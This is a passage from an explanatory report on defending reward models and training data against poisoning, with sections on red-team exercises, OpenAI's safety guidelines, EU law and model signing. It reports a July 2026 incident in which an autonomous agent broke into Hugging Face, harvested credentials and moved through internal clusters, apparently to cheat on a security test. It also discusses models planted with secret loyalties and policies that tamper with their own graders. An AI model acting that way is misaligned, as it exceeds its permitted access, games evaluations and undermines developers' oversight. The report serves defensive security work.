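|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
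| Nobody can swap a widely deployed model or its prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tamper-proof tracking of all training data | Yes | No | No |

The author suspects that leading AI companies are at Plan C, under which a swapped model is purely a problem of information security. Plan B would be a temporary measure while companies build the systems for Plan A. The author recommends that researchers spend about 55% of any additional effort on Plan B, 40% on Plan A and 5% on Plan C.

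For Plans A and B, one team would try to poison a model and another would try to detect the attack. The defenders would first keep their methods fixed while the attackers gained more access. Once an attack succeeded, the attackers would keep their methods fixed while the defenders looked for a way to detect it. This would show which extra security measures are worth their cost. For example, companies might learn that defenders can win only if all the training data has been recorded, in which case the companies would need to start building the recording systems early. For Plan C, the note suggests building demonstration models with secret loyalties, in the hope of pressing companies to improve their security.

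Lamerton and Roger's results somewhat support the emphasis on data, because reading the training examples exposed more than questioning the models did. An auditor can read the examples only if the company has kept them, and can rely on them only if the company can show that the set is complete.

Plan A has two gaps for reward models. Its protection against swapping applies to widely deployed models, and a reward model may never leave the training cluster. "All training data" would also have to include the policy's answers and their rewards, which don't exist until the run starts. Forethought sees a related danger in data created midway through training, because an attacker with access to the half-trained model could design harmless-looking examples that corrupt it. The note suggests adding such data only after tracking and vetting its origin, but in reinforcement learning that would mean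 vetting nearly everything the policy writes.

Banerjee and Aarne propose a broader programme that combines protected infrastructure with audits of the data and the model, and adds monitoring after release in case all of those fail. One of their easier measures is to plant known malicious examples in the data and check that the filters catch them, since a missed example could mean someone has weakened the filters. They argue that companies may vet post-training data less carefully than text from the web because they underestimate the threat from insiders. They ask the US government to organise test attacks and to develop voluntary security frameworks through its standards institute, NIST.

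The main objection to both proposals is the time and resources they would take. Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of their measures would slow engineers down enough to discourage adoption. OpenAI's recent changes give some idea of the burden, although they protect more against dangerous agents than against poisoned rewards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers, and that stricter security has caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, which are permanent access rights that staff or software hold whether or not they need them.

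### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Many developers download reward models and preference data from Hugging Face, so a break-in there could affect training runs elsewhere. In July 2026, an autonomous agent running on OpenAI models got into Hugging Face's internal systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads. The agent then collected credentials and moved through several internal server clusters.

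Hugging Face confirmed unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that the company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). It was firmer about its own software packages and container images, which it "verified clean". According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a later technical report added that the company had found no unauthorised change shipped through its software supply chain and no database writes from the machines it examined.

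These findings do not prove that every hosted file was unchanged. Dubach notes that the agent could have had the access to make an unauthorised package without making one. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) describes a shared credential with administrator rights over a cluster. skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's count of about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover", so the record may be incomplete.

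The agent's apparent motive makes it less likely that it tampered with reward models. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying it believed the agent was trying to cheat on a security test and expected to find the reference solutions there. An intruder with the same access but a different aim might have looked for weights to replace.

A publisher's signature would let users check their downloads without waiting for the host's investigation. The publisher would have to keep the private key off Hugging Face and distribute the public key through another channel. A hash displayed on the same site gives less assurance, because an intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash. If the publisher never signed the original, users have to rely on the host's logs or find a copy from before the intrusion.

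### What OpenAI recommends and discloses

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, and is used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats safety cases that meet those industries' standard as a long-term aim.

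Several of the guidelines concern graders. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists human and automated review of training datasets, graders tuned to penalise cheating, and write-once storage for agent transcripts. Automated graders should not see the policy's reasoning. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that a developer should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including its use to generate data or score answers. A developer who found that a grader was corrupt could use a record of these uses to identify the models it had helped to train.

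The approval rules are stricter than the two-person rule in one respect. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that each senior reviewer can veto a run and that someone from another team must write a dissenting assessment. But the rules govern whether a run may start or continue, not who may edit a rubric halfway through. None of the three press accounts mentions signed reward-model weights, hashed preference data or a second approver for changes to a grader. They describe transcript storage but don't specify whether it includes the rewards.

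Outside assessors may be able to look further. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to material such as checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will assess, among other claims, the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, so its investigation should cover the graders. Zvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

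Access controls also have to keep the policy from reaching the grader, where it could raise its own reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training clusters cut off from the internet and continuous attempts by the company's own models to break out. These precautions need outside testing. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October.

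A developer could disclose more without giving away its methods by publishing hashes of its preference data, reward models and rubrics in the system card, the report that accompanies a model's release. The hashes would not reveal the contents, but they would commit the developer to particular versions that an auditor could later ask to see.

### Legal duties and signing standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning (manipulation of the training data) and model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components used in training). It doesn't mention reward models, although one could plausibly count as such a component.

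The article covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of how they are used, such as many that screen job applicants. A general-purpose chatbot isn't covered just because it is powerful. Separate rules require adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but they don't mention reward models either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the EU rules and a Californian law, applies its risk processes to models it has deployed externally and to some internal deployments. A reward model used only in training may not be covered.

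In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published a specification for signing models. The publisher signs a list of the hashes of all the model's files, and users can check their download against it. Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* extends this approach to the history of a model, using SLSA, a framework for recording how software was produced. A signature lets a customer confirm who released a reward model and that its files are unchanged, but the customer also needs the model's history to find out which preference data shaped it.
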